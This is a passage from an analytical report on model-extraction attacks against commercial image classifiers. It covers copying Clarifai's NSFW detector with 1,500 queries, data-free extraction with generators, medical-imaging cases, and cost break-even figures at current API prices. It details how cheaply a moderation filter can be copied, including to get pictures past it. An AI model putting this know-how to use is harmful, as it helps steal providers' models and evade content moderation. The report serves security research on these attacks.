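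The source of the test pictures may have helped the copy too. Yu and colleagues took both the queries and the test pictures from GitHub, and people who assemble a collection have their own idea of what counts as offensive. The copy learned from 1,500 of these pictures, while Clarifai built its model for customers in general. The copy might fall further behind on pictures from a dating site or a news archive. A test on a second collection would have shown whether it did.

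### What did the queries add?

The attackers had gathered their pictures already sorted into offensive and inoffensive groups, so they could have trained the same ResNet50 on those labels without querying Clarifai.

By a rough calculation, the queries bought little new labelling. Clarifai's labels matched the existing ones on 92.1 percent of the test pictures. If the same share matched on the 1,500 query pictures before anyone altered them, about 1,382 labels were the same and about 118 were different. The $1.80 then paid for about 118 changed labels, at roughly a cent and a half each, along with the confidence scores.

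Any of the 118 changes that replaced a correct label was a mistake by Clarifai. Training on these mistakes would tend to make the copy less accurate but more like Clarifai's model. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of what the queries added, because a model trained on the existing free labels might have scored just as well or better. A fidelity test, which measures how often the copy agrees with Clarifai's model, could have shown a benefit that accuracy does not.

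The scores add something that the existing labels lack. A picture that Clarifai scores at 0.60 is evidently closer to the boundary than one it scores at 0.99, and the copy can learn this difference. Altered pictures complicate the matter further, because Clarifai might label an altered picture differently from the original. To separate these effects, an experimenter would need four copies, all trained with the same settings:

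| | Existing labels, no queries | Clarifai's answers, $1.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | not reported | 76.10% |
| Pictures altered with FeatureFool | not reported | 91.60% |

Yu and colleagues report only the two copies on the right. The missing copy that matters most is at the bottom left, trained on altered pictures with their existing labels. The attackers could have reused those labels because an altered picture of a nude person normally still shows a nude person. If that copy had also reached about 91 percent, Clarifai's answers would have added almost nothing to accuracy. If it had stayed near 76 percent, Clarifai's answers would have been essential to the improvement.

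*Beyond Labeling Oracles* raises this doubt about model extraction in general, and the Clarifai experiment is an especially clear case. The doubt applies less to the flower attack, because telling 102 species apart takes expertise, and an attacker with unsorted flower photographs would need someone to label them. Most people can sort ordinary pictures into offensive and harmless, although the work is unpleasant. An attacker who started with unsorted pictures would get more from Clarifai's answers than Yu and colleagues did, but could not have picked 750 pictures of each kind in advance.

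### What a two-label test leaves out

Moderation covers more than nudity. According to Clarifai's description, *nsfw-clustering*, a related model that groups similar NSFW pictures, covers only nudity. Clarifai directs customers concerned about drugs or gore to a separate moderation model with five labels: gore, drug, explicit, suggestive and safe. A copy of the two-label detector cannot make most of these distinctions.

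Other companies' services return even more detailed answers. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety grades the severity of four kinds of harmful content, so a copy would have to learn the boundaries between severity levels as well as which pictures are harmful. The moderation company Hive's *Visual Moderation* documentation describes separate classes for different kinds of content, including swimwear, underwear and bare chests. Some of Hive's classes treat drawings and paintings the same way as photographs, so an attacker would need both artwork and photographs.

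Services like these can give one picture several labels at once. Yu and colleagues did not test their method on such models, but they expected that an attacker would have to design altered pictures with several target labels and choose the substitute more carefully.

The two-label test is still relevant to ordinary use of these services. Hive says that many of its customers don't moderate on each detailed class separately, and that some combination of three broad classes is enough to capture sexual or explicit content. A platform that only wants to hide such pictures could manage with a fairly simple copy.

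Rare categories would be harder to copy. Suppose one picture in 1,000 on a platform shows self-harm. A random sample of 1,500 pictures would contain one or two examples on average, with a 22 percent chance of containing none. An attacker would have to search for such pictures, as Yu and colleagues did when they filled half of their set with NSFW ones.

A balanced test set also hides how a filter would perform on a real platform, where most pictures are harmless. Yu and colleagues do not divide the mistakes into missed offensive pictures and false alarms. In the most extreme case, all 79 of Clarifai's mistakes were misses, which is 15.8 percent of the 500 offensive pictures, and all 84 of the copy's were false alarms, which is 16.8 percent of the 500 harmless ones. Now suppose a platform receives 100,000 pictures a day and 1,000 of them are offensive:

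| | Offensive pictures missed | Harmless pictures flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai's model | 158 | 0 | 99.8% |
| The copy | 0 | 16,632 | 83.4% |

The gap has grown from half a point to more than 16 points, and the copy would send the platform's human reviewers large numbers of harmless holiday photos. The true split was almost certainly less lopsided, but the published figures do not rule out a large difference. The cut-off also matters. With a cut-off of 0.85 instead of 0.5, Clarifai's model misses more offensive pictures and raises fewer false alarms. Yu and colleagues do not give the cut-off they used for the copy.

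### How the companies responded

Yu and colleagues presented the attack at a security conference that began on 23 February 2020. Clarifai and Face++ had about two months' notice, while Microsoft, IBM and Google had about one month. Only Face++ is known to have replied, though any of the others may have replied later or made unannounced changes.

Clarifai did not change the parts of its service that outsiders could easily see. A ready-made classification model still cost $1.20 per 1,000 requests in April 2021 (Clarifai, 2021) and in February 2026. In April 2024, the NSFW detector still returned probabilities, the kind of detail the attack had used. Under Clarifai's February 2026 price list, pay-as-you-go customers could send up to 100 requests per second, enough to finish the whole attack in 15 seconds.

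Clarifai may have watched its traffic more closely after the warning, but a price list would not show that. It also had a legal remedy, at least on paper, because its terms of service forbid customers to use its services to build similar or competing products, directly or through someone else. A customer who copied the detector to sell the copy would probably breach the contract, even after paying for every query.

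### The same 1,500 queries at today's prices

Clarifai's own detector may no longer be for sale. Raidová (2026), in *Top Clarifai Alternatives in 2026*, wrote that Clarifai had closed to new customers on 19 May and would end all its services on 17 July 2026. Raidová is head of marketing at Ximilar, a competitor seeking Clarifai's customers, and got at least one detail wrong by writing that Nebius was acquiring Clarifai's whole portfolio, when the deal left out the older vision models. Clarifai's *The Next Chapter* (2026), the founder's announcement of the deal, does not mention a shutdown date.

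Clarifai had already become slightly more expensive to try, because it retired its free plan in February 2026 (*Release 12.1*, 2026). An older Clarifai plan page shows that the free plan allowed up to 1,000 calls a month at one request per second, so an attacker could have sent the 1,500 queries for free over two months.

Google's equivalent is SafeSearch, which detects explicit pictures. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* listed the first 1,000 checks each month as free and the rest at $1.50 per 1,000. The 1,500 queries would cost 75 cents in one month, or nothing if spread over two. SafeSearch is also free on any picture for which the customer buys Label Detection, Google's general-purpose labeller, at $1.50 per 1,000, so an attacker could collect answers from both models for the price of Label Detection alone.

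Amazon charged $1.00 per 1,000 images for Rekognition in July 2026, so the attack would cost $1.50 without any discount. AWS's pricing page lists 1,000 free images a month for an account's first 12 months, which would reduce the bill to $0.50. Customers who joined after 15 July 2025 can also get up to $200 in credits. At $1.00 per 1,000, the full $200 would pay for 200,000 images, or 133 attacks of this size.

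Amazon's starting rate has not changed for years. The price cut in AWS's *Amazon Rekognition reduces pricing of all Image APIs by up to 38%* (2021) applied only to customers who send more than five million images a month, so a small attacker saved nothing. The free allowance was then 5,000 images a month, enough to cover the whole attack, but Amazon has since cut it to 1,000. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Image*, new customers have not been able to use batch image moderation since 30 April 2026, but this does not affect ordinary requests, which check one image at a time.

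Microsoft's free tier is the most generous for a small attacker. In November 2026, *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane*, the price page for the service formerly sold as Azure AI Content Safety, listed 5,000 free images a month, enough for the 1,500 queries more than three times over. At the limit, the service stops answering instead of charging for more. The public page shows a dash instead of a price for the paid tier.

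Specialist companies charge more. Hive listed image moderation at $3.00 per 1,000 requests in June 2026. In July 2026, Stream's *Moderation API pricing* listed a basic image check at $4.00 per 1,000. Its most comprehensive check, which also reads text in the picture and looks for child sexual abuse material, cost $10.00 per 1,000.

| Service | Price per 1,000 images | Free images per month | 1,500 queries at full price | 1,500 queries in one month, using the free images | Date of price |
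|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, possibly closed since | $1.20 | none | $1.80 | $1.80 | February 2026 |
| Google SafeSearch | $1.50 | 1,000 | $2.25 | $0.75 | September 2025 |
| Amazon Rekognition | $1.00 | 1,000, for a year | $1.50 | $0.50 | July 2026 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | not shown | 5,000 | unknown | $0 | November 2026 |
| Hive | $3.00 | not listed | $4.50 | $4.50 | June 2026 |
| Stream, basic check | $4.00 | not listed | $6.00 | $6.00 | July 2026 |

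Even Stream's fullest check would bring the bill to only $15. However, nobody has shown that 1,500 queries would be enough to make a good copy of the other services. Yu and colleagues attacked only Clarifai's detector, and the services return different kinds of answers. Google reports explicit content in six verbal steps from "very unlikely" to "very likely" and has no category for merely suggestive pictures, as Imagga found when it compared the services. Amazon returns detailed subcategories, which Imagga had to merge for its comparison.

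Copying a service with more categories would cost more, but perhaps not much more. An attacker on Azure who used 750 pictures for each of the four kinds of harmful content and 750 harmless ones, as in the Clarifai attack, would make 3,750 queries, still within one month's free allowance. It is unknown whether 750 pictures per category would be enough to learn the severity levels. Finding 750 suitable pictures of self-harm would probably be harder than paying for the queries.

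### Free detectors

Someone who only wants a nudity filter has little reason to copy a commercial one, because free models can do the same job. *NSFW Detection Machine Learning Model*, a detector trained on more than 60 gigabytes of data, was free on GitHub by September 2020, seven months after *CloudLeak* appeared. It sorted pictures into five classes, including pornography, sexually explicit pictures and harmless drawings, with 93 percent accuracy. A version that runs in a web browser is about 90 percent accurate with a small model and 93 percent with a medium-sized one, according to NSFWJS's *Client-side indecent content checking*. Wolfram's *"NSFWImage" (Built-in Classifier)* is a ready-made detector based on a model that Yahoo released openly.

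These figures come from the developers' own tests, so they do not show that the free models are better than Clarifai's. They do suggest that the copy, at 91.60 percent, was unremarkable as moderation software. A thief who wanted to sell a two-label filter would have competed with free products of apparently similar quality.

A free model is much less useful to someone who wants to get pictures past one particular company's filter. That attacker would still need a copy of that filter and have to check its fidelity before relying on it. Sending another 1,000 pictures as a test would raise the bill for the Clarifai attack from $1.80 to $3.00. On Azure, the attack and the test together would use half of the free monthly image allowance.

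## How much must an attacker know about the hidden training data?

Yu and colleagues copied Clarifai's detector with only 1,500 queries, but they started with relevant pictures. An attacker without such pictures may need 100,000 queries, or several million. Papers often describe both attackers as having no knowledge of the training data, because neither has seen the victim's training set.

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four starting points. An attacker may have some of the victim model's own training pictures, other pictures of the same subject, unrelated photographs, or only artificial images. Researchers use the term "in-distribution data" loosely for images of the same kind as those the victim model was trained on. It is often unclear whether the term covers, say, studio portraits when the model was trained on holiday snaps.

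CloudLeak, the attack by Yu and colleagues, is near the well-informed end of this scale. They sent flower images to flower models and face images to face models, using at most 3,320 queries per service. Laboratory studies often give the attacker data even closer to the victim's. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), for instance, splits each data set into 60 percent for training the victim, 20 percent for the attacker and 20 percent for testing, so the attacker has examples that the same people collected in the same way as the victim's.

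### Copying with unrelated photographs

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) designed an attack for someone who does not even know what the victim model's classes mean. The attacker sends the model photographs from a large public collection, such as ImageNet, and trains a copy on the scores it returns. They report making a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for $30.

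Knockoff Nets tested choosing photographs at random and choosing them adaptively. The adaptive method favours kinds of picture that get confident and varied answers from the victim and that the copy still gets wrong. CloudLeak looks for pictures that leave the substitute unsure. An attacker who does not know the victim's subject has a reason to look for confident answers from the victim, because a confident answer suggests that the picture belongs to that subject.

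Atli and colleagues repeated the random version with 100,000 ImageNet photographs per victim. Each victim returned its full list of scores.

| Victim's task | Classes also in ImageNet | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of everyday object | 42% | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| 43 traffic signs | none | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 kinds of animal and vehicle | none | 94.6% | 88.2% |
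| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | none | 71.1% | 53.5% |

The copy of the eye-disease model fell furthest behind, as expected, since ImageNet has nothing like a retinal scan. The traffic-sign copy was excellent even though ImageNet has no traffic-sign classes either, probably because the victim and the copy both started from a network trained on ImageNet. When Atli and colleagues attacked a small traffic-sign network trained from scratch, the copy reached only 54.5 percent accuracy against the victim's 91.5. The victim and the copy did not have to start from the same network, because a copy built on a different ImageNet network still reached 90.1 percent against the original victim. Customisable services often build on pretrained networks, so they may offer the attacker the same advantage.

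Unrelated photographs also lose much of their value when the service returns only a label. In a separate set of runs, accuracy fell from 54.8 percent with full scores to 18.0 percent with labels on bird species, and from 68.5 to 41.9 percent on everyday objects. If an attacker sends a bird recogniser a photograph of a piano, the label "raven" is nearly meaningless, while a full list of scores at least shows which species the model scores similarly. The traffic-sign copy lost less than a point. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 71.1 to 53.6 percent according to Atli and colleagues' table, although they describe the loss as low or zero.

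The photographs also have to be varied. When Atli and colleagues used retinal scans as queries against the other four victim models, the copies were 3.9 to 41.9 percent accurate.

### Copying without any photographs

The choice of public pictures matters more for some tasks than for others. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5 percent accuracy in *Data-Free Model Extraction*. Using CIFAR-100, which has other subjects from the same archive of small photographs, they made a copy with 93.5 percent accuracy. Copies made with photographs of house numbers reached at most 66.6 percent, and handwritten digits gave 37.2 percent. A model that reads house numbers was much easier to copy, and even random images gave a copy with more than 84 percent accuracy.

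Truong and colleagues then removed the need for photographs. Their attack trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, alongside the copy. The attacker sends each generated image x to the victim and measures the disagreement between the two models:

D(x) = Σ_c |v_c(x) − s_c(x)|

Here v_c and s_c are the raw numbers that the victim and the copy compute for class c before turning them into probabilities. The attacker has to estimate v_c from the victim's scores. The attacker adjusts the copy to make D smaller and the generator to make D larger, so the generator keeps producing images on which the copy does not yet match the victim.

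To improve the generator, the attacker must know how D changes when the pixels change. Calculating this exactly would require the victim's weights. The attacker therefore shifts the image by a small amount h in a random direction u and queries the victim again:

slope in direction u ≈ (D(x + hu) − D(x)) / h

Each shift uses another query, which helps explain why these attacks need so many. Truong and colleagues needed 2 million queries to reach 99 percent of the victim's accuracy on house numbers, and 20 million to reach 92 percent of it on CIFAR-10.

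*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) uses a cheaper signal from earlier research, which the attacker can calculate without querying the victim. The attacker trains two copies of the victim and trains a generator to produce images on which the copies disagree, since at least one of them must then differ from the victim. The method needs only the victim's labels, and with 10 million queries it reached 85.24 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the copy reached 56.42 percent, compared with 77.28 percent for the victim.

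Their main concern was that the copy's accuracy swings up and down, because every change to the generator changes the kind of image the copy learns from. Attackers with real pictures do not have this problem. With an earlier method, the copy's accuracy was 51.43 percent after 7.4 million queries and 74.10 percent after 8.8 million. Without real pictures to test the copy on, the attacker can't tell when to stop.

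Nguyen and colleagues steady the process by keeping a permanent generator with settings θ. In each round they adapt a temporary version, θ′, to the current copies and move the permanent version part of the way towards it:

θ ← θ + r(θ′ − θ), where r sets the size of the move

The temporary version then makes the images for that round's queries. The gradual moves help the permanent generator keep features that were useful in many rounds. The method also retrains the copies on stored images from earlier rounds. Between a quarter and halfway through the query budget, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76 percent, compared with 61 percent for the earlier method. By the last quarter, the gap had shrunk to two percentage points.

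Even this attack used some real pictures, because Nguyen and colleagues chose two adaptation steps per round by comparing the accuracy of different settings on CIFAR-10. An attacker with no test pictures could not make that comparison. They tested the attack only on small images, so it is unknown how many queries it would need for full-sized photographs.

| Attacker's pictures | Attack | Victim | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
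|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Yu and colleagues | Microsoft, 102 flowers | 2,550 | 90.69% | 88.14% |
| Unrelated photographs | Orekondy and colleagues, repeated by Atli and colleagues | 200 bird species | 100,000 | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| Artificial, full scores | Truong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 95.5% | about 88% |
| Artificial, labels only | Nguyen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10 million | 95.55% | 85.24% |

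The rows can't be compared exactly because the victims differ, but the query budgets grow by a factor of thousands from the top of the table to the bottom.

### Do the queries or the pictures do the work?

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues argue that when attackers have good pictures, most of their success comes from those pictures. The argument begins with a classifier with two inputs, x and y, whose boundary is the line y = αx, with α = 1. Customers send only points with x between 20 and 80. The model also answers queries with x between 0 and 20 or between 80 and 100, but nobody needs those answers.

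If the boundary follows the same line from 0 to 100, the attacker has one unknown, α, and Shafran and colleagues count two data points as enough. A query at x = 10 is then as useful as one at x = 50. If the boundary follows a different line in each of the two outer regions, each new line adds a slope and an intercept, so there are 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 unknowns and the attacker needs six points. With two lines in each outer region, there are 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 unknowns and the attacker needs ten points.

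An attacker who does not know where the customers' region lies can also estimate α wrongly. Suppose the boundary below x = 20 is y = 40 − x/2. At x = 10, the attacker finds the boundary at y = 35, assumes that a single line runs through the origin, and concludes that α = 3.5. At x = 50, the copy puts the boundary at y = 175 instead of y = 50. An attacker who knows that customers stay between x = 20 and x = 80 can ignore the outer lines and still needs only two points.

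Ten points are not many, and the counts assume that each point gives an exact equation, which a label does not. The argument is stronger for images, because the photographs that customers send are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and nearly all of an attacker's queries could fall outside it. Whether those queries are wasted depends on how closely the model's behaviour on strange images is related to its behaviour on ordinary ones.

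To test this, Shafran and colleagues built a hybrid victim that removes the connection. It checks how confident the original CIFAR-10 model is about a picture, and returns that model's real answer if the confidence is above a set threshold. Otherwise, it returns a false answer from a second model.

Shafran and colleagues built the second model from 5,000 training pictures of each class, grouping each class into five clusters by the pictures' features. Each of the 50 clusters is linked to a wrong class. The hybrid finds the cluster closest to the incoming picture and returns scores typical of the wrong class linked to it. For example, a picture of a house number that falls near a cluster of trucks might always be labelled a frog. Because the false answers look plausible and follow a pattern, a copy can learn them, and the copies they trained did so to some extent.

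However, a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a picture resembles its training data. For 59 percent of random-noise images, the original model's confidence was above 90 percent. Shafran and colleagues therefore halved the model's raw numbers before turning them into probabilities, which makes every answer less confident. For two classes with raw numbers 4 and 0, this lowers the top probability from 0.98 to 0.88. After the change, almost no random-noise images scored above 90 percent.

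### What a small share of the training set is worth

The attackers in these experiments had a random share of the victim's training set, which for CIFAR-10 has 50,000 pictures. The ordinary victim was 95.54 percent accurate. An attacker who queried it with 10 percent of the training pictures, and nothing else, got a copy that was 79.21 percent accurate. With half of the pictures, the copy reached 92.09 percent.

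Shafran and colleagues then let the attackers add other pictures until they had sent 50,000 queries. The extra pictures improved accuracy by up to 50 percent for an attacker with 1 percent of the training set, but by at most 1.4 percent for an attacker with half of it. The pattern held for bird species, indoor scenes and everyday objects, with both the random and the adaptive selection from *Knockoff Nets*. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the attacker's own data matter more than the strategy for choosing queries.

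Against the hybrid victim, the accuracy of copies made with the extra queries fell close to, or below, that of copies trained only on the attacker's share of the training set. Even 20 million artificial images did not make up for a lack of in-distribution images. This supports the argument that querying with unfamiliar images works only because ordinary models behave in related ways on familiar and unfamiliar images.

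The strictest versions of the test are much less convincing, because the hybrid also gave false answers to genuine CIFAR-10 pictures:

| Confidence threshold | None | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine pictures that got a false answer | 0% | 7.4% | 15.9% | 40.5% | 99.7% |
| Hybrid victim's accuracy | 95.5% | 91.4% | 84.1% | 60.4% | 2.3% |

At the 99 percent threshold, the hybrid is wrong about almost everything, so nobody can make a good copy from its answers. The 75 and 90 percent thresholds give a fairer test. Shafran and colleagues present the hybrid as a measuring tool rather than a defence that a company should use.

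Shafran and colleagues also compared labelling the attacker's share of the training set with the victim's full scores, with its labels alone, and with the true labels. The copies were almost equally accurate in all three cases. Full scores helped mainly when the attacker had few in-distribution pictures and filled the budget with very different ones. With random images, scores raised accuracy from 26.43 to 47.24 percent when the attacker had 1 percent of the training set, but only from 81.31 to 82.56 percent when it had 10 percent. They call the victim a "labeling oracle" because it supplies little beyond labels.

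That comparison has a weakness, because the attacker's pictures came from the victim's own training set. A network usually labels nearly all of its training pictures correctly and with high confidence, so its answers are almost the same as the true labels. A real attacker would normally be using new photographs of the same subjects. On those, the victim would make more mistakes and give less certain scores, and the three copies might differ more.

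### Replies to the objection

Atli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that attackers lack suitable pictures. Research collections, search engines and data vendors can supply large numbers of unlabelled images on almost any subject. By contrast, *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, says that attackers typically have little or no access to the proprietary training data and have to use substitutes. Truong and colleagues say that suitable pictures are often hardest to find for the most valuable models, whose value comes from private data.

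These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different models. Anyone can collect photographs of dogs, but few people outside a factory have X-rays of its welds. Shafran and colleagues themselves treat collecting CIFAR-10-style pictures as practically free when they compare the cost of copying a model with the cost of paying people to label images. For such everyday subjects, the attacker lacks labels, so "only" getting labels from the victim may be all the attacker wants.

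Some attackers also need the provider's own judgements rather than correct labels. Shafran and colleagues measure success by accuracy and exclude attacks that aim for exact imitation. The difference matters for a moderation endpoint, because whether a picture of a swimsuit counts as suggestive depends on the provider's policy. Workers hired to label the picture would give their own opinions, so someone who wants to predict what a particular filter will let through has to query that filter.

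### Medical scans and the price of an expert's label

Shafran and colleagues name medical data as an exception to their doubts, because expert labels are expensive. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (Raj, Swaika and colleagues, 2025) tests such a case. The victim model detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images and was trained on 1,255 images of 218 patients. The attackers had none of these images. They took frames from 64 public ultrasound videos, ignored the accompanying diagnoses, and sent 5,000 frames to the victim model, which returned only labels.

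Raj and colleagues also used the thousands of frames they had not sent. They trained one copy on the 5,000 answers, then a second on both the answered and the unanswered frames. For the unanswered frames, the second copy learned from the first copy's predictions and from those of a slowly updated average of itself, but only where the first copy was more than 95 percent confident. With their best network design, this raised accuracy from 71.31 to 77.05 percent, compared with the victim's 90.16 percent. The copy detected 90 percent of cancers, close to the victim's 93 percent, but it raised false alarms for 24 percent of the patients' images without cancer, compared with the victim's 10 percent.

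Raj and colleagues point out that the copy beat two radiologists, who scored 70.00 and 68.30 percent, but the comparison is shaky. The models' percentages fit a test set of 122 images, which would give the copy's score a standard error of nearly 4 points. The radiologists' scores come from an earlier paper and don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 122, so they may refer to a different test. Overlapping groups of researchers also produced the victim model and the public videos, so the videos may resemble the victim's data more closely than any an outside attacker could find.

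The second medical victim, which detects COVID-19 and bacterial pneumonia in lung ultrasound with 89.91 percent accuracy, was harder to copy. Pictures from the right kind of scanner were evidently not enough to copy it well. No copy was more than 66 percent accurate, and the one trained with the new method recognised only a third of the COVID-19 images, compared with 83 percent for the victim.

The attack used many queries, sending four times as many images as the gallbladder model was trained on. But it reduced the need for medical specialists, whom a competitor would otherwise have to pay to examine thousands of frames.

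Raj and colleagues also tried their method on ordinary photographs, again with 5,000 queries and labels only. Their best copy of a CIFAR-10 model was 74.85 percent accurate. A method using artificial images reached only 12.86 percent with 500,000 queries, though it was designed for millions. The strategy for choosing pictures also affected accuracy. Among the older methods, choosing varied pictures gave 68.02 percent, slightly more than the 65.89 from choosing at random, but choosing the pictures on which the copy's predictions were least certain gave far less, 47.53.

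### Posed faces and everyday faces

Knowing only the subject of the victim model's training images may also not be enough to copy the model well. Liang and colleagues trained copies of Amazon's emotion detector on four collections of faces and tested each copy on all four. The table gives each copy's fidelity on each collection.

| Queries came from | Tested on KDEF | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW | Tested on FER+ |
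|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF, posed studio faces | 77.78% | 33.64% | 37.35% | 33.42% |
| RAF-DB, faces from the internet | 59.90% | 63.53% | 48.03% | 49.68% |
| ExpW, faces from ordinary photographs | 67.36% | 57.38% | 71.09% | 65.85% |
| FER+, small black-and-white faces | 55.21% | 48.34% | 53.14% | 63.20% |

The copy made from posed faces agreed with Amazon on 78 percent of posed faces but only 34 percent of everyday photographs from the internet. It had learned how Amazon labels exaggerated expressions in a studio. For Face++, agreement fell from 74 to 38 percent. Yu and colleagues also queried Face++ with posed faces from KDEF, so their copy may be less accurate on everyday photographs.

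The number of queries does not explain the KDEF copy's failure, because FER+ supplied about as many pictures and the copy made from FER+ agreed with Amazon on 48 percent of the internet faces. The copy made from ExpW generalised best. It matched Amazon on FER+ slightly more often than the copy made from FER+ itself. ExpW supplied by far the most queries, so the number and variety of its pictures may both have helped.

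Liang and colleagues did not know what data Amazon had used to train its detector. In one sense they did not need to, because the best queries for someone who wants to use a copy are pictures like those it will handle. An attacker who plans to filter party photographs, for example, needs party photographs, whatever data the provider used.

### Which models are easier to imitate?

Fixed models of everyday subjects are generally easier to imitate, because the attacker can gather plenty of varied, relevant pictures and set some aside for testing. A provider that sells the same model to every customer also has to make it work on common kinds of pictures.

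Moderation is a partial exception because the pictures that matter most are rare in ordinary collections, so the attacker has to search for them. Atli and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem. Their CIFAR-10 victim model labelled few ImageNet photographs "horse", and the copy recognised only 79 percent of horses, compared with the victim's 96 percent.

Custom models vary much more in how easy they are to copy. The garden centres' flower recogniser is about as easy to copy as a fixed model, since anyone can photograph flowers. The hardest target would be something like a factory's detector of hairline flaws in its own parts, because the factory holds nearly all the relevant pictures. An outsider would have to send either unrelated photographs, which worked poorly for eye disease, or millions of artificial images. They would also have no genuine pictures to test the copy on. If the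 factory's software showed only labels, unrelated photographs could work even less well. Medical models are in between, because patients' scans are private but similar scans are often public.

Keeping the training data private gives much less protection if the factory's model is only a logistic regression on top of an unchanged public network and returns exact scores. An attacker who identified the network could then solve for the added weights, as described earlier, using almost any varied photographs. This corresponds to Shafran and colleagues' example of a single line running from 0 to 100, where a query far from the customers' region is as informative as one inside it.

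## How far does the price per query limit copying?

Ordinary query prices deter most attackers who have no real pictures, because they need millions of answers, but hardly affect attackers who have good pictures and need only a few thousand answers. Queries are only part of the cost of a copy, and whether the total is too high depends on the price of a legitimately obtained model of the same quality.

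### What the attacker pays for

An attacker pays for queries, pictures and computing. Suppose the attacker sends q queries at a price of p each, gathers m pictures at an average cost of c, and spends T on training. Copying then saves money only if:

q·p + m·c + T < H

H is the cost of the cheapest legitimate way to get an equally good model, such as paying people to label pictures or downloading a free model.

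q and m can be very different, because an attacker can send several versions of one picture. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), a paper on copying models through their answers, therefore sets separate budgets for the attacker's queries and distinct inputs. The attack on Microsoft Custom Vision described earlier used 30,000 ImageNet photographs and about 13 queries per photograph. At $1 per 1,000 queries, that would cost roughly $400, even though the photographs were free.

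The same paper treats training as free, since a provider controls access to its service but not what attackers do on their own computers. But for small attacks, training can cost more than the queries. AWS charges $1 per hour to train a model on Custom Labels, its customisable service, and gives examples in which training takes about ten hours. That would cost about $10, more than five times the $1.80 that Yu and colleagues spent on queries to Clarifai.

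Oliynyk and colleagues note that the prices reported for attacks on public services cover the queries but not training the copy or searching for a suitable design and settings. They also recommend counting any pictures the attacker sends to check the copy. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their query counts leave out tuning the attack. Running their 20-million-query attack twice to find good settings would double the query bill.

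### Two break-even prices

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran and colleagues count an attack as successful if it costs less than developing the model and the copy is as accurate as the victim. They list collection, labelling and training as the main costs, but their inequality covers only the first two:

n(p_l + c_c) > n_a(p_la + c_ca)

The left side is the developer's cost, where n is the number of pictures in the data set, p_l is the price of labelling one, and c_c is the cost of collecting one. On the right, n_a is the number of pictures the attacker sends, p_la is the price of each answer, and c_ca is the cost of collecting or making each picture.

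CIFAR-10, for example, has 60,000 pictures. Labelling them all would cost $2,400 at Amazon's price of 4 cents per label, or $2,000 at Google's price. These totals don't include any cost for collecting the pictures.

The first attacker sends 20 million artificial images, which also cost nothing to collect. To spend less than the developer, this attacker needs:

20,000,000 × p_la < $2,400, so p_la < $0.00012

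The second attacker sends only 3,000 pictures, or 5 percent of the data set, and breaks even at a much higher price:

3,000 × p_la < $2,400, so p_la < $0.80

Amazon's starting price of $0.001 per image is about eight times the first limit and one eight-hundredth of the second.

However, neither attacker gets a model as good as the original, so $2,400 overstates the cost of the honest alternative. Paying people to label the 3,000 pictures used for the second copy would cost $120. Shafran and colleagues found that models trained on true labels and on the victim's answers were almost equally accurate, so the fair limit is about 4 cents per query, the price of a human label.

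The copy made with 20 million queries was less accurate than the one that Shafran and colleagues trained on 25,000 of the original pictures, and labelling that many by hand would cost $1,000. The limit for 20 million queries is therefore no more than $0.00005 each. These corrections lower both limits but do not change either result. At a tenth of a cent per query, the 3,000 queries cost $3, which is less than the $120 for labelling by hand, but the 20 million cost $20,000, which is more than the $1,000 for labelling by hand.

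The comparison is simpler in terms of r, the number of queries the attacker sends for each picture in the victim's training set. Copying costs less than labelling that set by hand if:

r·p < p_l, so r < p_l / p = $0.04 / $0.001 = 40

Most of the attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed used between 0.01 and 1 queries per training picture, well below 40. Attacks with artificial images and millions of queries used at least 100 per picture. The usual price of a query therefore separates these two groups quite well.

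Shafran and colleagues conclude that people often exaggerate the practical threat of copying, because the attacker's costs are comparable to the victim's. Their conclusion holds for artificial images at these prices, but it is much less convincing for an attacker who has relevant unlabelled pictures, because paying a person to label a picture costs about 40 times as much as querying Amazon's service.

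### The bill at $1 per 1,000 queries

| Queries | Bill | Example | What the bill rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | $1.50 | Clarifai's moderation detector, copied with relevant pictures and a pretrained network | Almost nothing |
| 12,000 | $12 | Microsoft's emotion detector, copied by Liang and colleagues with about 84% fidelity | Almost nothing with a commercial purpose |
| 100,000 | $100 | Models of birds, objects and road signs, copied by Atli and colleagues with unrelated photographs | Copying a model that has a free equivalent |
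| 20 million | $20,000 | A CIFAR-10 model, copied by Truong and colleagues with artificial images | Copying most models of everyday subjects without real pictures |

The queries in the first three rows would cost a company less than paying an engineer for an hour or two. Most experiments in the review by Oliynyk and colleagues used fewer than 50,000 queries, which would cost less than $50 at $1 per 1,000. The last queries also tend to improve the copy least. According to Liang and colleagues, the *INVERSENET* attack reached 45 percent fidelity on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries, 70 percent with 5,000, 81 percent with 10,000 and 82 percent with 15,000. At the same price, the first 10,000 queries would cost $10, and the next 5,000 would add $5 to the bill and one percentage point to the fidelity.

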